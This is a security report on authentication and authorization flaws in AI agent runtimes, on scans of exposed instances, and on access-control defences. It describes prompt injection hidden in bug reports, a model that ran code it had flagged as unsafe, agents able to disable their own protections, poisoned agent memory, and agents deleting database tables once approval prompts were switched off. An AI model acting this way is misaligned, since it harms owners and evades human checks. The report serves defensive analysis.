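Kodathala built aiAuthZ, a program that checks a caller's identity and rights before a tool runs. With aiAuthZ, none of the dangerous calls from the 15 models reached a tool. The test's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the rules barred non-owners from the tools that each attack needed. Still, the result shows that an enforced rule applies in the same way whichever model the owner chooses. But the rule must cover every route to the tool. When two agent runtimes kept their own shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools instead, and aiAuthZ never checked those calls.

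### Approvals and containers in two commercial agents

The IBM researchers tested two proprietary products in 2025, partly to see whether stricter development and review had made such products safer than open-source ones, and found similar weaknesses.

One product was the GitHub assistant for fixing bugs. A repository's owner started it by adding a tag to a bug report. The assistant's developers treated the tag as the owner's consent to anything the agent then did. But GitHub's formatting lets an author include text that the assistant reads but the page does not show. An outsider who was allowed only to open bug reports could therefore hide instructions in one, and the owner would unknowingly approve them by tagging the report.

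The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of approved shell commands. Some of those commands could start others, so the testers could still run whatever they wanted on the server.

The other product let users build their own chatbots and give them tools. The testers asked an agent to write code that would give an outsider control of its server. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The testers could also bypass the model, because a debugging page ran custom tools directly.

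Both products ran this code in containers, which should have limited the damage. But the chatbot product's container allowed unrestricted connections to the internet and held certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage also kept data between sessions, so one user might have been able to read files left by another.

Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. OpenClaw usually runs with the owner's full rights on the machine and can reach its own program files, so a manipulated agent could in theory change its own code or settings and switch off its protections. The researchers think this risk comes from letting an agent act as its user, and that no single patch would remove it.

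The testers had the GitHub assistant's source code, although they believe a determined attacker could have worked out similar information. Two products are also too few to show how common these weaknesses are. Neither product had a missing login, so the tests are most useful as evidence of what an intruder can do after getting in.

### What is new and what is only more common

Eykholt and colleagues consider many agent vulnerabilities to be familiar weaknesses in a new kind of software. Much of the Ruflo case supports this view. An open database exposes its contents whether or not an agent uses it, and an open shell was dangerous long before language models existed.

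Shell access alone was enough to give a flaw in MCP Connect, another bridge for MCP tools, a near-maximum severity score. According to OSV's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026), MCP Connect required no login by default and let callers run operating-system commands. The flaw scored 9.8. Ruflo's flaw was rated the same on every measure except harm to systems beyond the vulnerable one, which raised its score to 10. Once an attacker can run commands, the scale has almost no room left to reflect stolen model keys or altered memory.

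An agent can also be less dangerous than an ordinary website. PraisonAI's older server let strangers start only the workflow that its owner had configured. If that workflow only summarised public weather reports, the missing login might cost the owner little more than the model fees.

Containers also reduce some of the harm. Ruflo's container separated the shell from the rest of the owner's machine, but it did not protect the provider keys inside it or the memory, which the bridge could change. No container can restrict what an attacker does with a copied key on another company's servers.

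Companies have long combined powerful tools, stored credentials and scheduled jobs in the servers that automatically build and release their software. Agent runtimes have made this combination more common and brought it to personal computers, often with the owner's email account attached. People who would never have run a build server now have to secure something with similar powers.

Malicious activity that resembles normal work is also an old problem, since intruders have long tried to use valid accounts. Agents make it harder to spot because their normal work is so varied. The added difficulty is smaller for an agent with a few fixed tasks, because its owner can still recognise an unusual command.

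Altered memory comes closest to being new. Attackers have long planted harmful content in websites' databases, such as a script that runs in the browser of everyone who opens a page. Developers can prevent that attack by making the site display stored text instead of running it as code. That defense doesn't work for an agent, because its memory is useful only if stored text influences what it does. The false policy in AgentDB was an ordinary sentence stored where real policies belong, so checking its format would not have exposed it. Mote therefore recommends recording where each entry came from and keeping earlier versions, so that an owner can restore the memory to its state before the intrusion.

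## How exposure is measured and why the counts disagree

An intruder can misuse an agent's shell, keys and memory only after reaching its runtime. Security companies scan the internet to estimate how many runtimes a stranger could reach. Their counts for OpenClaw in 2026 range from about 17,600 to more than 600,000. Most of these are counts of exposed instances, meaning running copies that respond to connections from the public internet, whether or not they require a login.

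### How a scan works

Suppose Ana moves her household agent to a rented server and opens it to the internet so she can use it at work. A scanner first sends a connection request to every public address on one or more ports, the numbered connection points on a machine. OpenClaw's gateway normally uses port 18789. Ana's server accepts the connection, so the scanner records its address and port.

Checking hundreds of ports on every address takes a long time. Cruz's analysis for the security company Bitsight, *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, describes a separate probe that checked only port 18789. The probe could cover the whole internet in a few hours, so Bitsight ran it every day from 27 January to 8 February 2026.

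An open port does not show which program is listening, so the scanner requests the page at that address and compares the reply with known examples. It may look for a title such as "OpenClaw Control", the small icon that browsers show in a tab, or a distinctive set of headers. It can also reduce the page's text to a short code, called a hash, and look for other servers whose pages have the same hash.

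The scanner then has to remove duplicates. If Ana's gateway answers directly on port 18789 and a reverse proxy also forwards traffic to it from ports 80 and 443, the scanner records the same agent three times at one address.

Some products display their version. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), an analysis by the security company Hunt.io, reports that OpenClaw's page reveals it less directly. The page's script files have different names in each build, so a scanner can identify the version from them. It can then look up the flaws known in that version, but it usually cannot see whether Ana has turned on the settings that a particular flaw requires.

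The last step is to check whether the server requires a login. For OpenClaw, a visible control page is not enough to tell. In Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an early study by another scanning company, most instances displayed the page but required a token to use it.

### Measuring without breaking in

Computer misuse laws differ between countries, but they generally prohibit accessing a system without permission. Researchers normally treat probing ports, identifying the product, reading its version and noticing a login prompt as lawful, because these steps use only what the server sends to every visitor.

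Confirming that a server has no login is harder, because the tester must send a request that only an authorised caller should be able to make. The most cautious test opens a connection, notes whether the gateway refuses it and closes it. Even that might count as unauthorised access in some countries. Reading Ana's conversations, guessing her password or running a command would mean using the access, which would require her permission. Bitsight demonstrated such actions on its own copy of OpenClaw, and Cruz says the company did not try to access anyone else's.

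Scans miss weak passwords because the only way to find one is to guess it. Bitsight's copy accepted the single letter "a" as its token, and a scan would record such a server as protected.

### The OpenClaw counts since January

In the latest dated count, Censys found more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw control panels (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*). Sabin's article appeared on 13 October, but the figure probably dates from July, like Censys's wider count of AI software. The number was higher in the spring, when Censys saw 85,478 panels on 7 April, up from two on 11 January (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

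SecurityScorecard, which rates organisations' security, published its study on 9 February. It counted 40,214 instances, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Soon afterwards, a news story, *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, reported the higher total.

Other figures come from searches of scanning companies' data. CyberDesserts' blog post *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) used Censys data for 31 March. Cyera used the search engines Shodan and ZoomEye in May. The largest number, 605,904, comes from a public watchboard described in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*. The watchboard also promotes a product for securing agents.

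| Date in 2026 | Data from | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Instances with "Moltbot Control" or "Clawdbot Control" as the page title |
| By 3 February | Hunt.io | 17,590 | Search results for all three product names in the title, on any port |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Distinct instances on port 18789, added up over 13 days |
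| By 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Instances recognised by their icon, on 28,663 addresses |
| February | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Instances, after further scanning |
| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Instances on four ports |
| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Control panels |
| May | Shodan | Over 65,000 | Publicly accessible instances |
| May | ZoomEye | Over 180,000 | Publicly accessible instances |
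| Probably July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Control panels |
| Undated | Public watchboard | 605,904 | "Active" instances, with no method given |

### Ports, fingerprints and names

Hunt.io searched one collection of scan data for OpenClaw in several ways, and differences in the ports searched explain nearly all of the gap between two of its counts. A search of page titles on any port returned 17,590 results, while a search for a fingerprint of the response headers, run only on ports 18789 and 18791, returned 8,260. The title search found 8,258 instances on port 18789. About half of the instances it found were on other ports, mostly 80 and 443, which reverse proxies commonly use.

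Bitsight and CyberDesserts searched only OpenClaw's own ports, so they probably missed many instances behind proxies. This weakens CyberDesserts' claim that exposure fell by about 53% between February and 31 March. CyberDesserts compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with a four-port search of Censys data. A week later, Censys's own count was 85,478, about a third higher than the count CyberDesserts got from the same scanner.

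Censys's two counts of control panels are better evidence of a decline. The count fell by about 37% between April and July, assuming Censys counted panels the same way both times. Some owners may have stopped using OpenClaw, and others may have moved it behind a tunnel or VPN, where a scan would not find it. Censys noted in January that many owners reportedly used Cloudflare's tunnels and that nobody had published a count of them.

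The project's name changes also affected the results. Censys's January search left out the title "OpenClaw Control", which Bitsight had first seen the day before. The search probably missed few instances as a result, because only 8.8% of the titles that Hunt.io found in early February used the new name. The same search in April would have missed far more.

### Addresses, old records and decoys

SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, an average of 1.4 instances per address. Some of those addresses may have held several agents, and others a single agent that answered on several ports, as Ana's did.

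Totals also grow when a scanner keeps old records. Suppose Ana's hosting company gives her server a new address every week. After four weeks, a cumulative count could include her agent four times, while a one-day snapshot would include it once. Bitsight's figure of more than 30,000 is cumulative, so fewer instances may have been online on any single day.

Slow scans undercount the instances online on a given day. By 27 January, Bitsight's general scanner had recorded almost 1,000 instances since the start of the year, but about 350 on that day. Cruz explains that the scanner had covered only part of the internet that day, so the true number online was higher.

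Both effects may have contributed to the rapid increase in SecurityScorecard's count. Its first search, by page title, found 24,034 instances, and a later one, by icon, found 40,214. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the continued growth to new users, but also explains that the first 40,000 came from only 24 hours of scanning. Some of the later increase may therefore have come from scanning more of the internet, or from continuing to count instances that had gone offline.

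Old records could also explain why ZoomEye listed nearly three times as many instances as Shodan in the same month. Cyera gives neither its search terms nor its date limits, so different fingerprints are just as likely an explanation. CyberDesserts argues that Shodan finds only a small fraction of instances because it relies on servers that name their own software. But Cyera's Shodan figure is slightly higher than the one CyberDesserts got from Censys.

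Decoys also add to the totals, because a convincing one, such as the one Fogel and Cohen placed on port 18789, looks like a real gateway to a scanner. Censys (2026) says in a preview of its annual report that it removed some industrial control systems from its counts after deciding they were probably not real devices.

Censys's count of addresses with exposed AI software also fell between the preview and the final report, from about 294,000 to 267,915, although decoys may not have been the reason. Its October 2025 baseline fell by a similar proportion, so the estimated growth over nine months stayed at a little over 60%. For this kind of data, a trend from one scanner is more reliable than its total.

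The watchboard's figure is the least credible. Censys's count of 267,915 addresses covers 44 AI products, yet the watchboard lists more than twice that many instances of OpenClaw alone. Poor data spread easily during the excitement over OpenClaw. For example, Cruz found that a widely shared map of OpenClaw locations actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

### What SecurityScorecard's 63% refers to

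According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, SecurityScorecard found that 63% of observed deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could run code remotely on 12,812 instances. These numbers cannot describe the same group, because 12,812 is only 32% of the 40,214 instances that the company counted. SecurityScorecard's own article gives the vulnerable share as 35.4%.

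The 63% may be a share of the 24,034 instances in the first title search. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* gives a count that is 63% of that total. The same 15,200 panels would be 35.4% of about 43,000, which is close to the total shortly after the study. If this is right, the share fell because the total grew, which could happen without any owner upgrading. SecurityScorecard has not confirmed this arithmetic, but it is a good reason not to apply the 63% to 40,214 instances or to 135,000.

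The figure of 12,812 also needs care. Techzine lists three flaws alongside it, all fixed in version 2026.1.29:

- CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to open a malicious link.
- CVE-2026-25157 affects the Mac app and requires a malicious project path.
- CVE-2026-24763 lets code escape from a Docker sandbox, so the attacker must first influence what runs inside it.

None of these flaws lets a stranger run code just by connecting to the gateway. The 12,812 are therefore probably instances whose version had at least one of the flaws, rather than machines that anyone could take over. Gateways before version 2026.1.29 were also dangerous because they could run without a login and could mistake visitors behind a proxy for the owner. The count does not separate out instances set up in either of these ways.

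OpenClaw listens on 0.0.0.0 by default only inside containers, although SecurityScorecard describes this as the general default and partly blames it for the exposure. Cruz describes owners who chose an open address so they could use the agent from anywhere. When the browser then blocked the control page, they commonly installed a reverse proxy or turned on a setting that disabled OpenClaw's device checks.

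### Two accounts of CVE-2026-25253

Hunt.io describes CVE-2026-25253 differently from Techzine. It reports that a web address on the gateway exported the owner's stored credentials to anyone who requested them, without requiring a login. If so, a stranger could have stolen the credentials from any unpatched instance with one request.

The project's advisory and depthfirst both describe a token leak through a link, as does *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026).

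Hunt.io's account is probably wrong. Its published searches matched stored pages, certificates and headers, and none of them tested whether the export address existed. It also treats Clawdbot and Moltbot as separate offshoots of OpenClaw, although they are its earlier names. On 3 February, Hunt.io advised owners to apply patches "as soon as they become available", although the fix had come out four days earlier. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) attaches the same CVE number to ClawJacked, a different flaw.

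Hunt.io describes more than 17,500 instances as vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253, but that count probably includes some that were safe from this flaw. Its searches did not exclude patched versions, and the panels already titled "OpenClaw Control" were probably patched. The count also omits vulnerable gateways that listen only on loopback, because an internet scan cannot find them, although a link attack still works on them.

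### From reachable to compromised

Several more conditions must hold before an exposed instance leads to harm for its owner. The table traces these conditions as far as the data allow, using SecurityScorecard's study of OpenClaw and Censys's July count of n8n, a workflow platform that people use to connect AI agents to other services. Hinton (2026) reports the n8n results in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*.

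| Stage | OpenClaw, February 2026 | n8n, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers from the internet | 40,214 instances | 113,926 servers |
| Shows an active control panel | 23,505 | Not counted separately |
| Lets a stranger in without a login | Not measured | Not measured |
| Runs a version with a serious known flaw | 12,812 | 76,991 |
| Has a flaw that a stranger could exploit as the server is set up | Not measured | Not measured |
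| Attackers have broken in | Not measured | Not measured |

Missing logins caused many of the failures in PraisonAI, Langflow and Ruflo, but neither scan measured how common they were. The closest evidence for OpenClaw is O'Reilly's check in January, which found eight open panels, but a rate can't be calculated without the number of panels examined.

Multiplying percentages from different studies would not establish how many installations both lack a login and run outdated software. Owners who leave out a login may also be slow to upgrade, in which case the overlap would be larger than the multiplication suggests.

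Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher. Leaving out the flaws that need particular settings barely changed the share. The typical server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. But a flaw that requires an account can still score above 9.0, so 76,991 is not the number of servers that someone without an account could enter.

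SecurityScorecard linked 549 OpenClaw instances to earlier breach activity. SiliconANGLE (2026) takes this as a sign that attackers had already compromised some of the environments. That may be true, but they did not necessarily get in through OpenClaw. An instance's address may even have belonged to someone else at the time of the breach, because cloud and hosting companies reassign addresses between customers. In a sample of 2,500 addresses that Hunt.io examined, 98.6% belonged to such companies.

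### Other runtimes and MCP servers

Counts of other agent software are also weak evidence about logins. Censys found that the number of exposed Langflow servers increased by 169% in the nine months to July 2026, but this count includes any server that responded, whether or not it required a login.

FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* summarises research by TrendAI that found 1,467 exposed MCP servers, apparently in late 2025. Of these, 1,227 used an outdated connection method. Seventy hosts had a tool that runs database queries.

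They presumably learned this by requesting each server's list of tools. If so, those 70 hosts responded to an unauthenticated client, and many probably had no login. A server might still require a login before it runs a tool, so the figure is not a rate of missing logins. A larger study could use the same kind of request to measure how many servers give their tool lists to unauthenticated clients, since requesting the list does not run any tools.

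Two organisations have counted programs that use AI agents to attack or test networks. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed instances of 15 such programs on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Most of the increase came from PentestCode, whose count tripled to more than 600. People may have installed hundreds of new copies, or Shadowserver may have improved the fingerprint it uses to recognise the program.

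The most common of these programs, ARTEX, made up about 70% of Shadowserver's total on most days, or more than 2,500 instances. Censys counted 1,465 hosts on 5 November (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). New installations in the weeks between the two counts could explain some of the difference, as could the problems that affect the OpenClaw figures.

### A flaw that no version count could include

Cairn, another program on Shadowserver's list, was at the centre of an attack that Amazon described on 20 November 2026. According to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), the attacker told a group of AI agents to get shell access to servers belonging to East Asian universities. Amazon has moderate confidence that the attacker is linked to China.

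Amazon could follow the attack closely because the attacker's Cairn server was open to the internet without a login. Anyone who found it could read the agents' instructions and results.

The campaign lasted about 48 hours, and most of it failed. The agents spent some 16 hours on one university's database without success, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another server. The third target ran MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. The agents found that its upload function let them write files outside the intended folder. They went from exploring the application to writing files in about 11 minutes, and then took full control of the server.

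Nobody had published this flaw before the attack. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 23 November, more than two months later, and gave federal agencies until 26 November to patch it. In the PraisonAI case, by contrast, a scanner arrived within hours of an advisory.

A version count includes only published flaws. On 8 September, when the campaign began, it would have missed the flaw in the MONAI Label server because it had not yet been published. It may also miss unreported flaws in OpenClaw and n8n servers outside the groups counted as vulnerable. The published figures can therefore understate the number of servers with exploitable flaws, even though they overstate the number that strangers could enter through known flaws.

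If attackers' agents can find new flaws quickly, it becomes more useful to know how many servers respond to strangers and how many of those require a login, because a login can keep strangers away from a faulty function that nobody has discovered yet. However, Amazon's case is weak evidence of how often agents will succeed, since the 11 minutes cover only one target and leave out the hours the agents spent on the others.

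## What the cases share, where they differ and which repairs held

Requiring a login can protect a function that has an undiscovered flaw only if the server checks the login at every entry point to that function. In most of the cases so far, developers fixed one entry point and someone then found a similar mistake at another.

The table compares twelve cases. The last column describes the first repair and gives the version that contained it, if the software has public version numbers.

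| Case | Check that failed | What the caller needed | What the caller gained | What the first repair closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PraisonAI's older server | Login | A network connection | Runs of the owner's workflow | One route (4.6.34); the server generator had the same fault |
| Langflow's public flows | Limit on what visitors may submit | The ID of a public flow | Code execution on the server | One route (1.9.0); other public functions could still run callers' code |
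| Langflow's automatic login | Login | A network connection | Administrator rights | The class, unless an old setting overrides the new default (1.13) |
| OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy | Identity, assumed from a local address | A connection to the proxy | The owner's rights | One route (2026.1.29); web pages could still exploit local trust |
| ClawJacked | Origin of a browser connection | A visit from the owner and a guessable password | Administrator rights | One route (2026.2.25); browser connections through a trusted proxy stayed open |
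| OpenClaw's chat senders | Identity, taken from a changeable name | An account on the chat service | A conversation with the agent | One route (2026.2.14 for Telegram); other channels still matched names |
| OpenClaw's owner header | Role, taken from the caller's claim | A valid token and control of a local process | Owner-only tools | One route (2026.4.22); the gateway still accepted some declared scopes |
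| OpenClaw's write tokens | Permission for each tool | A token with the write scope | Owner-only tools | One route (2026.3.1); other routes still widened scopes |
| ServiceNow | Identity, taken from an email address | A shared secret and a user's email address | An administrator account | Unclear; the public accounts do not say how account linking changed |
| Google Dialogflow CX | Separation between agents' code | Permission to edit one agent | Other agents' conversations | Unclear; Google has not described the change |
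| Moltbook | Permission for each database row | A key from the site's public pages | Every account on the site | One route; three more rounds of fixes followed |
| Ruflo | Login | A network connection | A shell, model keys and the agents' memory | The class, on the tool bridge (3.16.3) |

Eight of the twelve first repairs closed one route, two closed the class of flaw within limits, and the effect of the other two is unclear. Researchers write more about a product when its flaws recur, so these cases probably underrepresent repairs that fixed the problem the first time, and the counts do not give a rate for agent software in general.

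The cases differ most in what the caller needed to get in. In six of them, reaching the service was enough. The others required something more, such as an account, a token or the owner visiting a malicious page. The access a caller gained depended less on the type of mistake than on the tools the service exposed. A missing login gave strangers access to one fixed workflow on PraisonAI's older server, but to a command shell on Ruflo.

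### What 470 advisories show about one project

Suwansathit and colleagues give the most detailed account of why such flaws recur. They classified the 470 OpenClaw advisories by the part of the software an attacker would reach and by the stage of an attack at which each flaw would help.

| Part of OpenClaw | February sample | By 15 April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
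| Messaging channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules for shell commands | 46 | 77 |
| Tools | 40 | 69 |
| Container sandbox | 17 | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Other parts | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway accounts for 25.7% of the advisories and the messaging channels for 25.3%. The gateway also had more serious flaws than any other part, with seven rated Critical and 47 rated High.

Suwansathit and colleagues say the flaws recur because checks are scattered over many places, such as the separate sender checks in OpenClaw's 15 messaging adapters. They argue that one shared function for identifying senders, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws they attribute to changeable names.

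The pattern fits this explanation, but the study does not compare OpenClaw with a similar project that keeps its checks in one place. A mistake in a shared function also affects every channel, though one repair then fixes them all.

Parts of the study still use the February counts. Its detailed analysis of messaging covers 35 advisories, not 119, and its gateway analysis covers 40, not 121. Only 13 of the 35 messaging advisories fit the study's claim that the flaws had "a single recurring root cause" in changeable identity fields. Another 10 involved messages whose origin OpenClaw had not verified, and 12 involved leaked credentials or injected content. The study does not break down the 84 messaging advisories that came later.

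The February sample is also incomplete. According to the study's timeline, researchers had filed 223 advisories by the end of that month, 33 more than the sample contains.

These numbers can't be used to estimate the rate of flaws in other runtimes. The first 73 advisories came from a coordinated audit, and OpenClaw's popularity then attracted more researchers. A runtime with five advisories may be safer, or far fewer people may have looked for flaws in it. Even within OpenClaw, the counts partly reflect where researchers chose to look.

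### Paperclip: the same mistakes in another runtime

Paperclip is an open-source server for running groups of AI agents with shared tasks and settings, which its developers call "zero-human companies". *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026), a technical report for Oasis Security, describes three flaws in it. Two let an outsider run commands, one in each of Paperclip's two operating modes, and the third exposed data.

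An agent's settings in Paperclip can name a command for the server to run. This is a normal feature, but it lets anyone who can create and start an agent run commands with the server's rights.

In "authenticated" mode, users must sign in, but by default anyone could register without confirming an email address. Only an administrator could create a company directly, but a user with a lesser credential, called a board key, could create one by importing a file. New users could approve their own requests for a board key. An outsider could therefore register, import a company containing a malicious agent and start the agent.

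This flaw, CVE-2026-41679, scored 10.0. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-41679* confirms that the attack worked against the default configuration and required no prior credentials. Version 2026.416.0 fixes the flaw.

In the second flaw (GHSA-xfqj-r5qw-8g4j, scored 8.3), some functions lacked the login or company checks that this mode required. A caller who knew the ID of an agent's run could read issues from another company. Version 2026.416.0 fixes this too.

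In "local_trusted" mode, Paperclip listened on loopback and treated every request as the administrator's. An attacker could exploit this through DNS rebinding. The attacker sets up a site name that points both to their own server and to 127.0.0.1. After the victim's browser loads a malicious page from the attacker's server, that server stops responding. The browser then tries 127.0.0.1 but still treats it as the same site, so the page can send requests to Paperclip and read the replies.

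Like ClawJacked, the Paperclip attack went from a web page to a local server, but it required no password, whereas ClawJacked required a guessable one. The Paperclip flaw (GHSA-x8hx-rhr2-9rf7) scored 9.6. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 0.3.1 as the fixed version, while Layani's shorter summary gives 2026.416.0 for all three flaws, so 2026.416.0 or later is the safer choice for owners.

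Each of Paperclip's flaws resembles one in an earlier case. Paperclip had different rules for creating and importing a company, just as OpenClaw had different rules for changing its sender list directly and by chat command. Its unprotected functions resemble Langflow's, and its trust in loopback resembles OpenClaw's. The pattern therefore extends beyond the products in the table, but one more case cannot show how common it is, especially since Oasis Security also found ClawJacked and may have looked for similar mistakes.

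Oasis published its findings in August 2026, but the repaired version had been out since at least April. OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026), dated 23 April, describes another flaw fixed in version 2026.416.0. That flaw let someone with an agent's API key run commands on the server. An outsider could therefore have run commands there through an imported company, a web page or a copied agent key.

### Making a missing login impossible to overlook

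Several of the repaired runtimes now refuse to start if they would be open to the network without a login. In outline:

```
if address != LOOPBACK and not token:
    stop("Set a token before opening this server to the network")
```

OpenClaw and Ruflo both have this rule. It doesn't protect the server if a reverse proxy on the same machine forwards strangers' requests to loopback, or if the server ignores the token, as PraisonAI's `serve agents` command did before version 4.6.58.

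A server that requires a login can still have individual functions that do not check for one. In Paperclip's authenticated mode, a request without a login received a "no actor" identity and continued to the function it asked for. Each function had to reject such requests itself, so one forgotten check left that function open. The safer design reverses this:

```
PUBLIC = {"login_page", "health"}

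if function not in PUBLIC and not logged_in(request):
    return reject(request)
return run(function, request)
```

This design fails closed, because a function stays private until a developer lists it as public.

Layani recommends that login-protected services deny access by default. According to the report, Paperclip's developers added checks to the affected functions, showed less information to visitors who had not signed in and wrote more automated tests. The report does not say that they also made denial the default. Unless they did, a developer who forgot the check could still leave a new function open.

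Functions on the public list still need their own limits, as Langflow's public flows showed.

### Taking rights from the server's own records

The second group of repairs applies to callers who have logged in. One is to derive a caller's role only from credentials the server issued, as OpenClaw's MCP server has done since version 2026.4.22.

The server also needs sound rules for who receives each credential. OpenClaw's gateway gave some hook runs the owner's token, and Paperclip let new users approve their own board keys.

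To avoid becoming a confused deputy, an agent run also needs to keep the limits of the person or program that started it:

```
allowed = rights_of(caller) & rights_of(agent)
```

The `&` means the run may use only the rights that appear in both sets. OpenClaw has restricted owner-only tools this way since version 2026.3.1, so the office dashboard can no longer have the agent create a nightly job.

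The rule is harder to apply when a run creates something that outlasts it. If the dashboard can create jobs, the runtime has to store the dashboard's limits with each job, because the job will run later without a new request. The same applies when one agent passes a task to another.

### Putting the decision in one place

All of these rules work better if every request passes through the same code. For example, Paperclip's developers repaired company imports by writing one access check and applying it to both the preview and the import itself. Importing into a new company now requires administrator rights, and importing into an existing one requires access to that company.

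Suwansathit and colleagues propose a broader version for OpenClaw. A single checkpoint would receive each command with its details and a record of who started the request, such as the owner or another agent. They argue that this would have blocked the path from a tool call to the owner's machine, in which three components each made a reasonable decision without information about the whole sequence.

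One checkpoint is not enough if it receives false information, as probably happened in CVE-2026-32051, or if some paths avoid it.

Some repairs needed much more new code than others. The repairs for chat names mainly removed code, while the repair to OpenClaw's sandbox added 691 lines and removed six, because the sandbox had no checks of its own on how owners or agents configured a container. The study identifies the sandbox repair by code change, not by release number.

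A repair test should also try more than the original attack. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from Bluebear Security, argues that blocking one command does not prove the problem is gone, because an agent can often reach the same result another way. It recommends testing whether the harmful result is still possible for each affected agent, account and environment. For Paperclip, that would mean checking every way to create an agent, including imports.

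### aiAuthZ: a signature on every message

Two research projects have built access control for agents from the start, and their designers have tested both. aiAuthZ runs on a separate server from the agent. The agent has no password for that server and cannot change its rules.

Each user has a secret key. When Ana sends a message, her software uses her key to calculate a signature from the message's contents, her user name, the conversation, the time and a single-use random number. aiAuthZ checks the signature and rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that reuse a random number. When the agent later calls a tool, aiAuthZ applies the rules for the last person whose message it verified. If Ben writes that Ana has approved a transfer, the signature still identifies Ben.

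The rules can also limit what a permitted tool does, for example by listing the accounts that may receive money. aiAuthZ can keep passwords for other services on its own server and use them only after approving a call.

Kodathala tested the design on the nine *Agents of Chaos* cases that involved identity, authorization or exhausted resources. aiAuthZ blocked all nine. A version that had rules about tools but did not check who was asking blocked four. In the five cases it missed, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, so the rules could not block the impostor without blocking the owner. The test supports the value of identity checks, but Kodathala wrote both versions and did not run the competing products they represent.

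In a banking test with two models, aiAuthZ blocked a total of seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and password changes. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both models. No attack had succeeded on either model without aiAuthZ, so the measured effect was a loss of usefulness. The identity check did not help because the hidden instructions arrived while the agent was working for the legitimate user.

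aiAuthZ took at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, which is negligible beside a model's reply. It is harder to fit into everyday use. Ordinary chat apps do not sign messages in this way, so an owner who talks to an agent through Telegram would need extra software. Kodathala also connected aiAuthZ to a real OpenClaw installation, where it refused a shell command from a user who was not the owner, but did not try a complete destructive attack on it. aiAuthZ cannot stop harm from a series of calls that are each permitted.

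### SEAgent: rules about where information came from

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a program that uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules apply to every action and the agent cannot waive them. SEAgent gives each tool, agent and document store labels, such as whether its contents are trustworthy and how much harm it could do. It then records how information moves between these tools, agents and stores.

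The confused deputy problem also arises when one agent acts for another. For example, a user might install a search agent from an unknown developer, and that agent might secretly ask the agent that controls the front door lock to open the door. The lock agent is trusted and has permission to open it, but SEAgent blocks the request because it began with an untrusted agent.

No attack succeeded against SEAgent in two standard benchmarks. In one, AgentDojo, 39% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent in one set of trials. But with its memory component switched on, it got 50% of two-tool tasks right, compared with 74% for the unprotected agent, and tasks took up to about four seconds longer.

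These results depend on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people then corrected. SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary tasks, both because the agent had read Wikipedia, which carried an "unfiltered" label. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so an attacker could then hide instructions in a trusted source.

SEAgent also fails open, allowing any action that no rule covers, and its paper does not claim that the four test rules are exhaustive. There is even less evidence for groups of agents. The paper demonstrates the defence on worked examples, but its performance tests with several agents ran with the rules switched off, so the number of legitimate tasks the rules would block in that setting is unknown.

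Neither program replaces the runtime's own login, because a stranger who calls tools directly, as on Ruflo's bridge, may bypass both.

### The case for easy setup

Maintainers have reasons for permissive defaults. Many people install an agent to see whether it is useful and may give up if they first have to create keys, accounts and rules. A password can also seem pointless to someone trying the software alone on a laptop. OpenClaw's developers design for a single trusted operator, although researchers dispute how far that excuses flaws in its scopes.

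People may turn off security settings that get in their way. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who switched off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed their work. Two of the developers' agents later deleted tables in live company databases. The tables were temporary and the deletions were legitimate, but the agents could have deleted important tables just as easily. Salomon and colleagues present this as an anonymised example, not as evidence of how often it happens. They conclude that frequent prompts encourage people to click without reading, and that controls belong at the point where an action could do serious harm.

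Changing a default can break existing installations. Langflow tightened its login rules over several versions, and Paperclip's developers kept open registration because new users rely on it.

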